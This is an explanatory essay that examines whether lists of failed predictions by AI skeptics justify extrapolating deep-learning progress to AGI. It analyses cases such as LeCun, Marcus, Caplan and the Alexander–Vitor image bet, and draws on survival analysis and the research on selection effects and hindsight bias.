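# Does a remembered list of failed AI skeptic predictions justify extrapolating progress?

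## The argument that doubters of deep learning always lose

According to the track-record argument, skeptics have been wrong for years about what deep learning could not do, so their present doubts will also prove wrong and progress in artificial intelligence (AI) will continue. In deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, engineers train a neural network (a program with many layers of simple adjustable units) on large amounts of data. A skeptic here is anyone who predicts that an AI method will not reach a stated result, or will not reach it by a stated date. The word implies no judgement of the person.

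Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument bluntly in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He had worked at OpenAI on a team that studied how to control very capable AI, and had since founded an investment firm. He wrote that skeptics had claimed year after year that "deep learning won't be able to do X" and had soon been proved wrong each time. He concluded from the past decade that "you should never bet against deep learning".

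A footnote to that passage lists his cases, all about OpenAI's language models GPT-2 (2019), GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023) or their imagined successors. The AI researcher Yann LeCun predicted in 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" would be unable to reason about physical interactions in the real world. According to Aschenbrenner, GPT-4 did so with ease a year later. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of deep learning, predicted limits after GPT-2 that GPT-3 overcame, and more limits after GPT-3 that GPT-4 overcame. The economist Bryan Caplan bet that AI would not do well on his exams.

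Aschenbrenner's other evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. His main example is MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. When the best models could solve only about 5% of the problems, in 2021, its makers released it with a paper in which they warned that making models bigger would not be a practical way, on its own, to achieve strong mathematical reasoning. The best score was 50% by mid-2022 and over 90% by the time Aschenbrenner wrote.

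His forecast rests mostly on scaling, the practice of training larger networks on more data with more computing power, rather than on other people's mistakes. He estimated that computing power for the leading models was growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms added roughly another threefold. Together these had given GPT-4 between 30,000 and a million times the "effective compute" of GPT-2, and he expected a further factor of about 100,000 by the end of 2027. He also counted gains from "unhobbling", such as letting a model use tools or work through a problem step by step. He reasoned that if the last jump took models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler, another of the same size could take them to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

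AGI loosely means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but definitions vary, and the forecast date depends on the definition. Aschenbrenner, who called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", meant a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and he acknowledged that robotics might take longer. A full forecast of this kind, called a timeline, is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated level of ability.

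Aschenbrenner used the skeptics' record to argue that the trend would continue past obstacles. The obstacle that worried him most was the "data wall", the prospect that developers would run out of text to train on. Meta had already trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), while a large public copy of the web held perhaps 30 trillion after duplicates were removed. Training on the same text again helps only up to a point. He conceded that progress would plateau without something new. But he argued that deep learning had managed to "crash through every supposed wall" in the past decade, and his base case was that it would do so again.

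A weaker form of the argument is about who has to prove what. Aschenbrenner wrote that after a decade of steady gains in algorithms, the burden of proof lay with anyone who expected them to stop. In a blog post also titled *Situational Awareness*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly told his commenters that, given how surprising the last few years had been, the unworried now had to explain why AI had no appreciable chance of becoming very dangerous soon. He also said that nobody knew whether the cost of further intelligence would start to climb steeply. Aaronson's two statements are compatible, because deciding who should argue next doesn't determine how probable an outcome is.

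Axios (2024) repeated the argument in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, putting the trendlines and the skeptics who had been proved wrong at the top of its ten takeaways. It added that Aschenbrenner invests in AI, and that most experts at the time did not expect AGI to develop from the existing chatbots.

The attitude is older than his essay. Rich Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods that exploited more computing power eventually beat programs with human knowledge built in. A year later, Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that simple networks would become ever more intelligent as they grew, and complained that eminent people who had wrongly predicted failure in the mid-2010s had mostly never acknowledged their mistake. Gwern also admitted to having expected, before GPT-3, that the gains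 from size would tail off.

Sutton's essay is the best-known history of scaling's successes, but it offers only awkward support for this argument. It describes which methods win and gives no dates for future progress. Sutton also now uses that history to doubt large language models, the leading product of scaling. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake large language models, which depend on human text, and that this would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

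### The steps of the argument

Aschenbrenner makes the argument in a few sentences, and most people who repeat it do the same. Written out in full, it has four premises and two conclusions:

1. Skeptics predicted that deep learning would fail at many things.
2. Nearly all of these predictions failed, and soon.
3. The cases people remember represent the whole set of skeptical predictions.
4. Present doubts are of the same kind as the past ones.
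5. So present doubts will fail.
6. So progress will continue to AGI, at about the date the trend suggests.

Aschenbrenner asserts the first two. He never states that the remembered cases are representative, but the argument depends on it. Suppose skeptics had made a hundred predictions. Someone looking for failures could fill a footnote with three of them whether thirty or ninety-five had failed. Readers would see the same footnote in both cases, though they should be much more confident that the next doubt will prove wrong if ninety-five had failed.

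In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, Narayanan and Kapoor grant that deep learning has proved its skeptics wrong before, but they reject the premise that present doubts resemble past ones. Most of the older doubts were claims that a network would never be able to do some kind of reasoning, whereas the data wall is the concern that developers are running out of training data. Developers may find a way around it, but LeCun's mistake about physical reasoning is little reason to expect that they will.

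Aschenbrenner seems to have felt this himself, since he did not rely on the track record alone. He pointed out that labs had a strong incentive to spend billions on the problem. He also suggested that models could learn far more from the same data, comparing their training to skimming a textbook without stopping, as a student would, to work the exercises and discuss them. And he cited AlphaGo, which first learned Go by imitating human games and then improved by playing millions of games against itself. These arguments are about data, and their strength doesn't depend on the skeptics' record.

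### Three conclusions that need different evidence

People who use the argument tend not to distinguish three conclusions: that a given skeptic is unreliable, that a given obstacle will be overcome, and that a given level of ability will arrive by a given date. Each needs more support than the one before. Caplan's bet, the best documented of Aschenbrenner's three cases, illustrates the gaps between them.

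ChatGPT earned a D on Caplan's labor economics midterm. In January 2023, in *AI Bet!*, Caplan (2023) bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher of AI trends, $500 that no AI would get A's on at least five of six of his exams by January 30, 2029. About three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm, where 60 was enough for an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would have expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029.

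Aschenbrenner's footnote presents this as Caplan losing the bet. At the time, neither bettor considered it settled, because the bet required five A's and GPT-4 had one. Caplan refused to concede and gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning. Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, was pleased with the result but not yet sure that current AI was good enough to win. Caplan had still badly misjudged the speed of progress, by years, and he said so plainly.

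**This skeptic is unreliable.** Caplan's missed prediction is fair evidence that his judgement of AI was poor in early 2023. It is less clear that it helps us decide whom to believe next. Aschenbrenner himself notes that Caplan was famous for a perfect record in public bets before this one, so anyone who picked sides by track record in January 2023 would have picked Caplan. His record on other subjects did not carry over to AI. If a skeptic's doubts are no better than noise, they give no reason to expect either failure or success. A case for expecting success requires either skeptics who are wrong so regularly that their doubts are evidence of success, or a set of forecasters who were right. Dylan Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, relies on forecasters who were right, and counts most of Aschenbrenner's own predictions among the successes.

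**This obstacle will fall.** This claim is about an obstacle rather than a person, so supporting it requires knowing what causes the obstacle, whether the methods that removed earlier ones apply to it, and whether anyone is working on it. For Caplan's exams, the case was easy to make by the spring of 2023. A model had gone from a D to an A on one of his midterms within months, and his other midterms were very similar. To make the case for the data wall, Aschenbrenner had to bring in incentives and analogies to textbooks and Go.

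**This level of ability will arrive by this date.** An A in labor economics doesn't imply a date for AGI, on Aschenbrenner's definition or anyone else's. Predicting a date requires accounting for every obstacle, including those no skeptic has thought to mention, and knowing how quickly they will be overcome. If five independent obstacles stand between present systems and AGI, and each has a 90% chance of being overcome by the end of 2027, the chance that all five will be overcome in time is about 59%. With ten obstacles, it is about 35%. So a skeptic could be wrong about nine doubts in ten, and the forecast of AGI by that date could still be more likely to fail than to succeed.

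A believer in scaling can reasonably reply that the obstacles are not independent. If Gwern is right that many apparently separate defects of small networks disappear when the networks get bigger, then one cause removes them together and the joint probability stays much closer to 90%. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether there is such a common cause. A list of beaten skeptics is some evidence for one, but a series of separate inventions that each solved one problem would produce the same list. Aschenbrenner attributes AI progress in mathematics both to scale and to a separate invention, having models reason step by step, which he estimates is equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in computing power on such problems.

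Extrapolating progress also means estimating its speed. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, divides Aschenbrenner's forecast into the expectation that effective compute can grow by another factor of 100,000 by 2027 and the expectation that this growth will bring a comparable gain in ability. The errors of past skeptics are hardly evidence about the first, which depends on chips, electricity, money and algorithms. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you*, which criticizes believers, observes that they know success in principle is not enough and that they also need some idea of when it will come.

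Aschenbrenner wrote, more clearly than many who quote him, that spending on computing cannot keep multiplying for long, because by the end of the decade a single cluster might cost $100 billion or even $1 trillion, close to what companies or countries could afford. If the current surge does not produce AGI within five to ten years, he wrote, AGI "might be a long way out". So even if every current doubt about deep learning eventually proves wrong, AGI could still arrive decades after 2027.

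### The same argument against the optimists

Skeptics make the same kind of argument from optimists' track record. Caplan bet against AI because, he wrote, new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver at least 95% of the time. One of his readers objected that a person who always predicts "no" will be right 95% of the time and miss every technology that transforms the world. After GPT-4 took the exam, Caplan agreed that relying on base rates had failed, but he called the software the exception that proves the rule.

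The AI version of the argument is that the field has gone through repeated bouts of hype, so today's forecasts are probably too optimistic as well. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) examined that view for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organization, by tracing many old predictions to their original sources. He found real over-optimism, mostly between 1956 and 1973, but also that people commonly exaggerate the best-known examples. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years", but Minsky denied saying it.

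Other predictions did fail, and they also show that knowing an obstacle can be overcome doesn't tell us when it will be. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer did beat the world champion, but in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Simon was wrong about the date, but anyone who had said it could never happen was also wrong.

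## What counts as a failed prediction

A skeptic's prediction has failed if the skeptic said that something would not happen, readers at the time could tell what would prove it wrong, and that thing then happened. It must have happened in the sense the skeptic's words had at the time, and within any limits the skeptic set, such as a deadline or a particular method. People tend to drop these details when they retell a prediction, but the details can determine whether it failed. For example, Simon's chess forecast would have come true if he had left out the date.

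Many entries on lists of failed doubts do not fit this definition. Some are accurate reports of a fault that engineers later fixed. In June 2025, Marcus reported in *Image generation* that Google's Imagen 4 had failed in all four attempts to draw a horse riding an astronaut. Ten months later, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted a ChatGPT Images 2.0 picture of a horse riding an astronaut who was riding a pelican. Marcus's report was true when he made it and is now out of date. It would have been a failed prediction only if he had added that image models would never learn to do this.

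Other doubts concern one method, but people retell them as doubts about a whole field. Marcus recounts a famous case in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest neural networks were highly limited, and doubted that more complex ones would do much better. The proof still holds, but their doubt about more complex networks turned out to be far too pessimistic.

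A claim like "AI will never truly understand language" is too vague to be proved wrong unless the speaker names something that only a system with true understanding could do.

People judging a prediction sometimes change what it meant, and skeptics do this too. Marcus opened the same essay with a 2016 forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who thought it obvious that deep learning would read scans better than radiologists within five years. Marcus replied that by 2022 not a single radiologist had been replaced. Hinton had also said that people should stop training radiologists, so it was fair to bring up jobs. But his five-year forecast was about who reads scans better, and the number of employed radiologists doesn't settle that.

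### The famous doubts in their original words

Near the end of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He allowed that programs might come to beat anyone, but thought they would be generally intelligent and might get bored with chess and prefer to discuss poetry. His prediction failed outright in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue, which could do nothing except play chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. He had called the prediction a speculation, which affects how much we should hold it against him, but it still failed. People who remember him as saying that computers would never beat the best humans are mistaken.

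Marcus's questions to GPT-2 are harder to classify because nearly all his conclusions were in the present tense. In The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (January 2020), he typed the beginnings of sentences and let the model finish them. In its completions, two trophies on a table plus one more made five, and one cookie on each of four plates made 24. GPT-2 scored about 20.6% on a small benchmark of his own. He treated the model as a test of whether a system with almost no built-in knowledge could come to understand language, and wrote that "thus far it hasn't worked". His closing advice was to consider investing in different approaches.

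Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, repeated the questions two years later in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. He gave nine that GPT-2 had failed to an advanced version of GPT-3, which got five to seven right, depending on how strictly one marks. He also tried six questions that Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had used to expose errors in the original GPT-3, and the newer version scored four and a half.

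It is uncharitable to call Marcus's GPT-2 questions a failed prediction, because he never wrote that later models would get them wrong. He did infer from GPT-2's mistakes that the whole approach was on the wrong track, and that inference lost much of its support when larger models of much the same kind stopped making most of those mistakes. Alexander argued that Marcus's examples were no evidence of a deeper limit, since the next model usually got them right, but he also stressed that this did not prove Marcus wrong about such a limit.

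Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* quotes Marcus's reply that any given example had indeed become more likely to come out right, but that the underlying problem remained. Marcus also complained that Alexander had him saying GPT's mistakes "prove" the approach is doomed, when he meant only that they are evidence. Marcus then gave a 10% chance of reaching full AGI without a paradigm shift, against Alexander's 40%, as Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 228*. These probabilities state the disagreement much better than any list of silly answers. If AGI does arrive without a paradigm shift, a prediction of "never" will have been false, whereas Marcus will have given the outcome a quarter of the probability Alexander did.

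"Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", from March 2022, is more cautious than its title, which suggests that progress was stopping. Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and perhaps nearing diminishing returns. He pointed to research in which larger models became more fluent without improving much on truthfulness, reasoning or common sense. He noted that scaling laws, the regular improvement in predicting text as models grow, were observations that might not hold forever. Marcus proposed combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, the explicit rule-following that ordinary software uses.

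The essay did badly as a warning that progress in reasoning was about to stall, because most of the rise in MATH scores came after it was published. The rise is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that scale alone would not be enough, because part of the rise came from step-by-step reasoning, as Aschenbrenner acknowledges.

Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. The 2022 text partly supports this, since he wrote that no single approach would ever be enough. But he also wrote that limits might already have been reached, and anyone who took that seriously at the time would have expected slower progress than followed. The prediction partly failed, but its claim about AGI is still unresolved.

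LeCun's prediction about physical reasoning is the clearest failure in Aschenbrenner's footnote. In a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object will move too, but LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this, so a machine trained on text would never learn it, however powerful it was.

LeCun gave no deadline, but a single model could prove him wrong, and Aschenbrenner says GPT-4 did. *Sparks of AGI and What are World Models* describes a related test. Asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, GPT-4 began by laying the book flat on a level surface. The prediction failed outright unless we require the same test on a model that had only ever seen text, which a strict defender of LeCun could ask for because GPT-4 could also take images as input.

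LeCun used the example to support a wider claim, that nobody can make a machine intelligent by training it purely on text. He still says that training on text alone will never lead to human-level intelligence, according to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*. That claim is unresolved and may remain so, because developers now also train their models on images and by trial and error, and nobody may ever test how far text alone can go. In the same interview LeCun called self-supervised learning, in which a network learns by predicting hidden parts of its data, "our best shot", and he thought that learning from video could give machines some physical common sense, so his claim was not a doubt about deep learning.

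### The bet between Alexander and Vitor

Alexander's bet with Vitor, one of his commenters, is better evidence than any of these cases because the two agreed in advance on what would count. It began in June 2022 with OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which made attractive pictures but mixed up who was wearing or holding what. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, which means combining parts into a whole with the right relations between them. Alexander expected such faults to go away "with a few months of future research". Vitor thought they came from the lack of an internal model of the world, and that truly solving them looked "AI-complete", or about as hard as building human-level AI.

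They bet $100 on how well an image model would handle five prompts, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. One prompt asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, and another for a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. On June 1, 2025, the best image model they could access would get ten tries at each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one picture was right in every detail. Gwern would settle any dispute.

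Three months later Alexander announced that he had won. He thought Google's Imagen had got three prompts right: a cat in a top hat, the llama, and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. His readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI had ten of its raters check the pictures. Nine accepted the best cat picture, and they split evenly on whether the llama had a bell on its tail. None thought the farmer, who was a robot because Imagen's terms did not allow human figures, looked like a farmer. That made one clear success out of five, and Alexander agreed to wait.

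Forecasters answering Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) put the chance of a win that year at about 90%, but when Surge AI tested DALL-E 3 in January 2024, it passed on only two of the five prompts. By the end of 2024, graders disagreed about Google's Imagen 3, which Alexander gave three out of five and a reader gave four in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*. On June 1, 2025, ChatGPT 4o got all five right, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

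So Vitor's prediction that image models would not pass the test by the deadline failed outright. But anyone who had added it to a list of failed predictions in September 2022, when Alexander first claimed victory, would have done so more than two years too early. Alexander's forecast of a "few months" failed too, at least by the standard of the bet, because the models took between two and a half and three years to pass.

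The bet doesn't settle whether image models have mastered compositionality. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that the models had mastered it. He asked the same model for a row of characters that included a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. The model failed four times in a row. Marcus pointed out that publicly discussed prompts may end up in a model's training data, so success on them shows little about how it would handle new ones.

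He also predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, though "easy" leaves room for argument. Alexander had once stated a similar idea more precisely, in a passage that appears in Scene Wiki's *Gary Marcus*. He gave a 30% chance that Marcus could still find at least three fairly normal situations in which, more than half the time, the best language models made ridiculous errors that a human teenager would not make.

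### Why "never" can only lose

Vitor's prediction had a deadline, so he could have won on June 1, 2025. Most of the famous doubters made open-ended predictions, which could never be proven right. One success would refute "AI will never do X," but no amount of waiting would confirm it. The opposite prediction, "AI will one day do X," can be confirmed by a success but never refuted by failures. A list of settled predictions of these two kinds will therefore contain only losses for skeptics and wins for enthusiasts, whatever the truth about AI.

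Some arithmetic shows how much information this hides. Suppose skeptics made 100 "never" claims ten years ago, and each has the same yearly chance h of being refuted, spread evenly through the year. In any short stretch of time, the fraction of standing claims that fall is h times the length of that stretch. It follows that a share e^(−ht) of the claims is still standing after t years, and that the share refuted is 1 − e^(−ht). Compare a fast world, where h is 0.3, with a slow one, where h is 0.03:

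| | Fast world (h = 0.3) | Slow world (h = 0.03) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuted after ten years | 95% | 26% |
| Still standing | 5% | 74% |
| Failures among settled claims | 100% | 100% |
| Average time the refuted claims lasted | 2.8 years | 4.8 years |
| Chance that a new "never" falls within three years | 59% | 9% |

In both worlds, someone who looks only at settled claims will find that all of them failed. How quickly they failed does little to distinguish the worlds either. In the slow world, a typical claim stands for decades, but the claims disproved within the first ten years lasted less than five years on average, because the slower ones have not had time to fail. Finding that skeptics were soon proved wrong therefore fits both worlds fairly well, but predicting whether a current doubt will be disproved in the next three years requires knowing which world we are in.

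Medical researchers' standard way of handling this problem is survival analysis. When a trial ends, many of the patients are still alive, and nobody knows how much longer they will live. If the researchers studied only the patients who had died, every treatment would appear to have a death rate of 100%. Survival analysis includes the living patients too, so a patient who is alive after ten years counts as ten years of observation without a death.

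In its simplest form, the method divides the number of deaths, here refutations, by the total years of observation. In the slow world, the 26 refuted claims stood for a total of about 124 years, and the 74 unrefuted ones have stood for 740. Dividing 26 by 864 gives 0.03 per year, the correct rate. Leaving out the unrefuted claims would mean dividing 26 by 124, which gives 0.21, seven times too high. The same mistake in the fast world gives 0.36 instead of 0.30, so a tenfold difference between the two worlds would look less than twofold.

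Real doubts differ in age and difficulty, so a constant h is too simple. The rate will drop if the easiest doubts are refuted first, and it may rise if companies spend more each year. The Kaplan–Meier method, the usual tool in medicine, allows the rate to change. At each refutation, the analyst calculates the share of then-open claims that survived it, and multiplies these shares to get the fraction still unrefuted at any date. The calculation can include claims made at different times, each for as long as someone has been able to observe it.

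The method needs a dated list of doubts that includes those nobody has refuted, so it can't be applied to Aschenbrenner's footnote. It also needs a rule for claims that stop being tested before anyone refutes them. If developers stop building models that learn from text alone, the count of years that LeCun's wider claim has survived should stop too, because later years would count as surviving tests that nobody ran.

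The other remedy is for skeptics to give their predictions deadlines, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks did in 2018, so that they can turn out right as well as wrong.

Without deadlines, even an excellent skeptic can look foolish. Alexander made this point on Marcus's behalf in another passage on Scene Wiki. If people predict fifty enormous advances over the next ten years and only one arrives, Alexander wrote, that should count as a victory for Marcus, but people would point to the one advance and say Marcus's views had aged badly.

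### Who moved the goalposts?

Each side accuses the other of changing what words mean after the fact. The optimists complain of the AI effect, in which people stop calling something intelligence once machines master it. Hofstadter described the effect in the same book as his chess prediction and credited the idea to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. He later gave a good example himself when he told *The New York Times* in 1996, after Deep Blue had won a game against Kasparov, that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. LeCun similarly said in his Lex Fridman Podcast interview that recent progress in games such as chess and Go had shown how terrible humans are at them.

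Alexander describes the AI effect as a cycle. A critic finds simple tasks that a new model fails and argues that these tasks require true intelligence. A bigger model then completes them, and the critic finds slightly harder ones.

But Hofstadter may have changed his mind because he learned something. In 1979 he denied that a machine could play superb chess without general intelligence, and Deep Blue was strong evidence that one can. He was right to revise his view of what chess requires. Doing so would be unfair only if he then refused to count the old prediction as a failure.

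To show that a skeptic moved the goalposts, one would need an earlier statement by that person that doing X would be enough to show intelligence, and a later denial once a machine had done X. If one critic named chess and a different critic now names conversation, neither has moved the goalposts. Skeptics also more often say that X is necessary than that it is enough. Marcus, for example, wrote of compositionality that there would be "No AGI without it", which doesn't commit him to calling a system AGI once it has it.

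During the argument over GPT-3, the psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that every larger model would avoid the blunders of the one before. Even if it did, he wrote, that would not show that the models were approaching AGI. This arguably leaves it unclear what would change his mind, but he stated his standard before the results were in.

Skeptics complain that optimists prove a narrow point and then claim a broad one. Marcus made this complaint about the image bet, and Alexander's own words partly support it. When Alexander first claimed victory in 2022, he wrote that he did not want to claim that Imagen had "fully mastered compositionality", and offered the result as "some evidence". In 2025 he described the bet as a prediction that AI "would master image compositionality", though the terms had required success on three of five prompts. However, he ended the 2025 post with a more complicated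 prompt that ChatGPT 4o still could not draw correctly.

This shows that Alexander overstated what he had won. But the half-dozen failures Marcus found in under an hour aren't enough to show that image models lack the broader ability, because he was looking for failures. A fair test would draw new prompts at random from a range both sides had agreed on, so that memorized or hand-picked examples couldn't decide the result.

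It would also need a human comparison. Alexander asked a five-year-old the questions Marcus had used on GPT-3, and she got 73% right, compared with GPT-3's 63%. Publishing only her wrong answers could have made her look incapable of reasoning too.

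## How failed predictions come to be remembered

A list of failed predictions can be accurate in every entry and still give readers a badly wrong idea of how often skeptics fail. This can happen through a selection effect, in which some cases are more likely than others to enter the sample. Before a doubt about AI can appear in a footnote like Aschenbrenner's, a skeptic has to state it in public, a journalist or blogger has to report it, people have to remember it once the outcome is known, and an advocate has to pick it as an example. If failed doubts are more likely than sound ones to get through these stages, readers of the footnote will overestimate how often skeptics fail.

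Suppose skeptics made 200 predictions and half of them failed. Suppose also that people remember a failed prediction with probability 0.2 and a correct one with probability 0.01. On average, they will remember 20 of the 100 failures and one of the 100 successes. About 95% of the predictions they remember will be failures, even though the skeptics were right half the time.

In general, the odds of failure among remembered predictions are the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities of being remembered, which is 20 here. With a ratio that large, the true failure rate hardly shows:

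| Predictions that really failed | Failures remembered | Successes remembered | Failures among those remembered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 8 | 1.6 | 83% |
| 50% | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| 80% | 32 | 0.4 | 99% |

Skeptics in the top row were right four times in five. But if three of their remembered predictions were drawn at random, all three would be failures 58% of the time, compared with 96% in the bottom row. Three failures in a footnote are therefore unsurprising in either case.

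These probabilities are invented, and 20 to 1 is a strong bias. But if failed doubts were slightly more than twice as likely as sound ones to pass each of the four stages, the combined ratio would be about 20. Psychologists have studied some of these stages, though not with predictions about AI.

### Who gets quoted

The best evidence about which experts get attention comes from politics. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts over almost 20 years, asking them to rate the likelihood of three possible outcomes on a scale from 0 to 10. Begley, in *Why Pundits Get Things Wrong*, reports that accuracy was unrelated to having a doctorate, policy experience or access to classified information, or to being liberal or conservative. But the more the media celebrated an expert, the worse the expert's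 forecasts were.

*Expert political judgment* (Tetlock, 2006) found modest correlations between experts' thinking style and both their overconfidence and their fame. "Balanced" thinkers, who tended to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other", were less overconfident (r = 0.37) and less in the limelight (r = 0.28). Neither figure directly measures how accuracy falls with fame. Tetlock thought that causes ran both ways, since overconfident experts are more quotable and may also seek more attention.

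Journalists also have little use for a forecast of no change. Cook, commenting on Tetlock's book, points out that an expert who thinks hard and concludes that things will go on as before is unlikely to appear in the press. The same is true of a researcher who expects the next language model to be somewhat better but still make mistakes. "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" makes a better headline than such a forecast, and more people will remember that title than the cautious wording of Marcus's essay.

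Selecting skeptics for bold, quotable predictions can raise the true failure rate of published doubts, because bold predictions probably fail more often than cautious ones. Even a complete list of famous skeptics' predictions might consist mostly of failures, but it would be a poor guide to the doubts of less quotable people. Famous optimists were selected in the same way, so their published dates for AGI are probably too early on average.

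People don't always remember pundits for their failures, however. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock discussed "hedgehogs", experts who explain most things by one big idea. He said they would be over-represented among those who had made the most far-sighted predictions of the past 50 years, though they were less accurate on average than more eclectic experts. His interviewer observed that people don't remember hedgehogs' wrong predictions very well. This bias is the opposite of the one in the example above, probably because admirers remember an expert's hits and opponents remember the misses. Most people who collect skeptics' predictions about AI disagree with the skeptics.

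### What people recall

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman tested this in *Availability* (1973) by playing students recordings of 39 names. Each recording had 19 famous names of one sex and 20 less famous names of the other. Of the 99 students who then judged whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

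Other students wrote down the names they could remember. On average, they recalled 12.3 of the 19 famous names (65%) and 8.4 of the 20 others (42%). So a recall ratio of about 1.5 to 1 was enough to mislead most people about which group was larger. That is much smaller than the ratio of 20 in the example, and by itself it would make a true failure rate of 50% look like 61%. But the students had heard the list minutes earlier, and the gap may well be wider for predictions people read years ago.

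Knowing that recall is unreliable may not be enough to correct for it. Tversky and Kahneman also asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often at the start of English words or in third place. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose the start for most of the letters, presumably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. Paying people to be accurate made no difference.

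An event can make a doubt about AI memorable, much as a famous name can for other predictions. When GPT-4 got an A on Caplan's exam, both bettors wrote about it, and Aschenbrenner had something to cite. If it had got another D, Caplan's prediction would have survived, but there would have been little to write about, as is usually the case when a skeptic turns out to be right.

Learning the outcome also changes how the original prediction looks. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975), students read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Students who weren't told how it ended gave a British victory a 34% chance. Those told that the British had won said the same facts had made this 57% likely. Fischhoff told different groups different outcomes, most of them false. In all 24 comparisons, students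 rated the outcome they had been told as more likely than students told nothing did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

People also misremember their own expectations. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, had Israeli students estimate the probabilities of possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. They later asked the students, without warning, to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, 67% of students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had when asked after two weeks, and 84% did when asked after three to six months.

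The effect was much weaker for events the students believed had not happened. Only 57% of the students mostly remembered giving these events lower probabilities than they had, which is not reliably different from chance. If the same holds for AI, people who see a model succeed will tend to remember having expected it, and a skeptic who wrote down a doubt will look unusually foolish by comparison. When a model keeps failing, fewer people will remember having expected that, so the skeptic gains less.

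The explanation should not rely too heavily on hindsight bias. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect (r = 0.17). Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists a successful replication with 890 participants in 2021 and failed ones in 2024 and 2025.

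### Lists of the optimists' mistakes

The last stage, in which an advocate chooses examples, can be explained without psychology. Anyone who wants a list of failed predictions can search for them, and people who distrust forecasts of rapid AI progress have done so too.

One version of the website Boys Who Cried AI listed 34 forecasts, from Herbert Simon's chess prediction to recent statements by the heads of AI companies. It marked 20 as closed and explained why each was wrong. The other 14 were still open. The list included no skeptics' errors and no optimists' forecasts that came true. Its preface explains why. The site collects forecasts that "the calendar has already refuted" and ones that are still open, so an open forecast that comes true will no longer fit either description.

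Some of the site's entries have the same faults as the lists on the other side. It grades Hinton's forecast about reading scans by the number of practising radiologists. It quotes Minsky's promise of a machine with average human intelligence without mentioning that he denied making it. It also assigns a deadline of 2021 to the computer scientist Andrew Ng's 2016 remark that AI could probably automate most one-second mental tasks "now or in the near future".

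Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* is more careful. It includes a prediction only if it came from a named, notable person, made a falsifiable claim about AI or automation, had a deadline that passed by August 28, 2026, and has a later assessment to cite. The page flags doubtful cases and says it is not a complete census. It lists 44 missed predictions by 30 people. Only two of these predictions were too pessimistic. Rodney Brooks expected the press to be reporting the end of the deep-learning era by 2020, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus underestimated chess programs in the 1960s.

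The rules exclude most failed predictions by skeptics, so the count does not show that optimists account for 95% of all failed predictions about AI. None of Aschenbrenner's three cases could qualify, because LeCun and Marcus gave no deadlines and Caplan's bet runs until 2029. Vitor's losing bet on image models did have a deadline, but Vitor, a pseudonymous blog commenter, is unlikely to count as notable.

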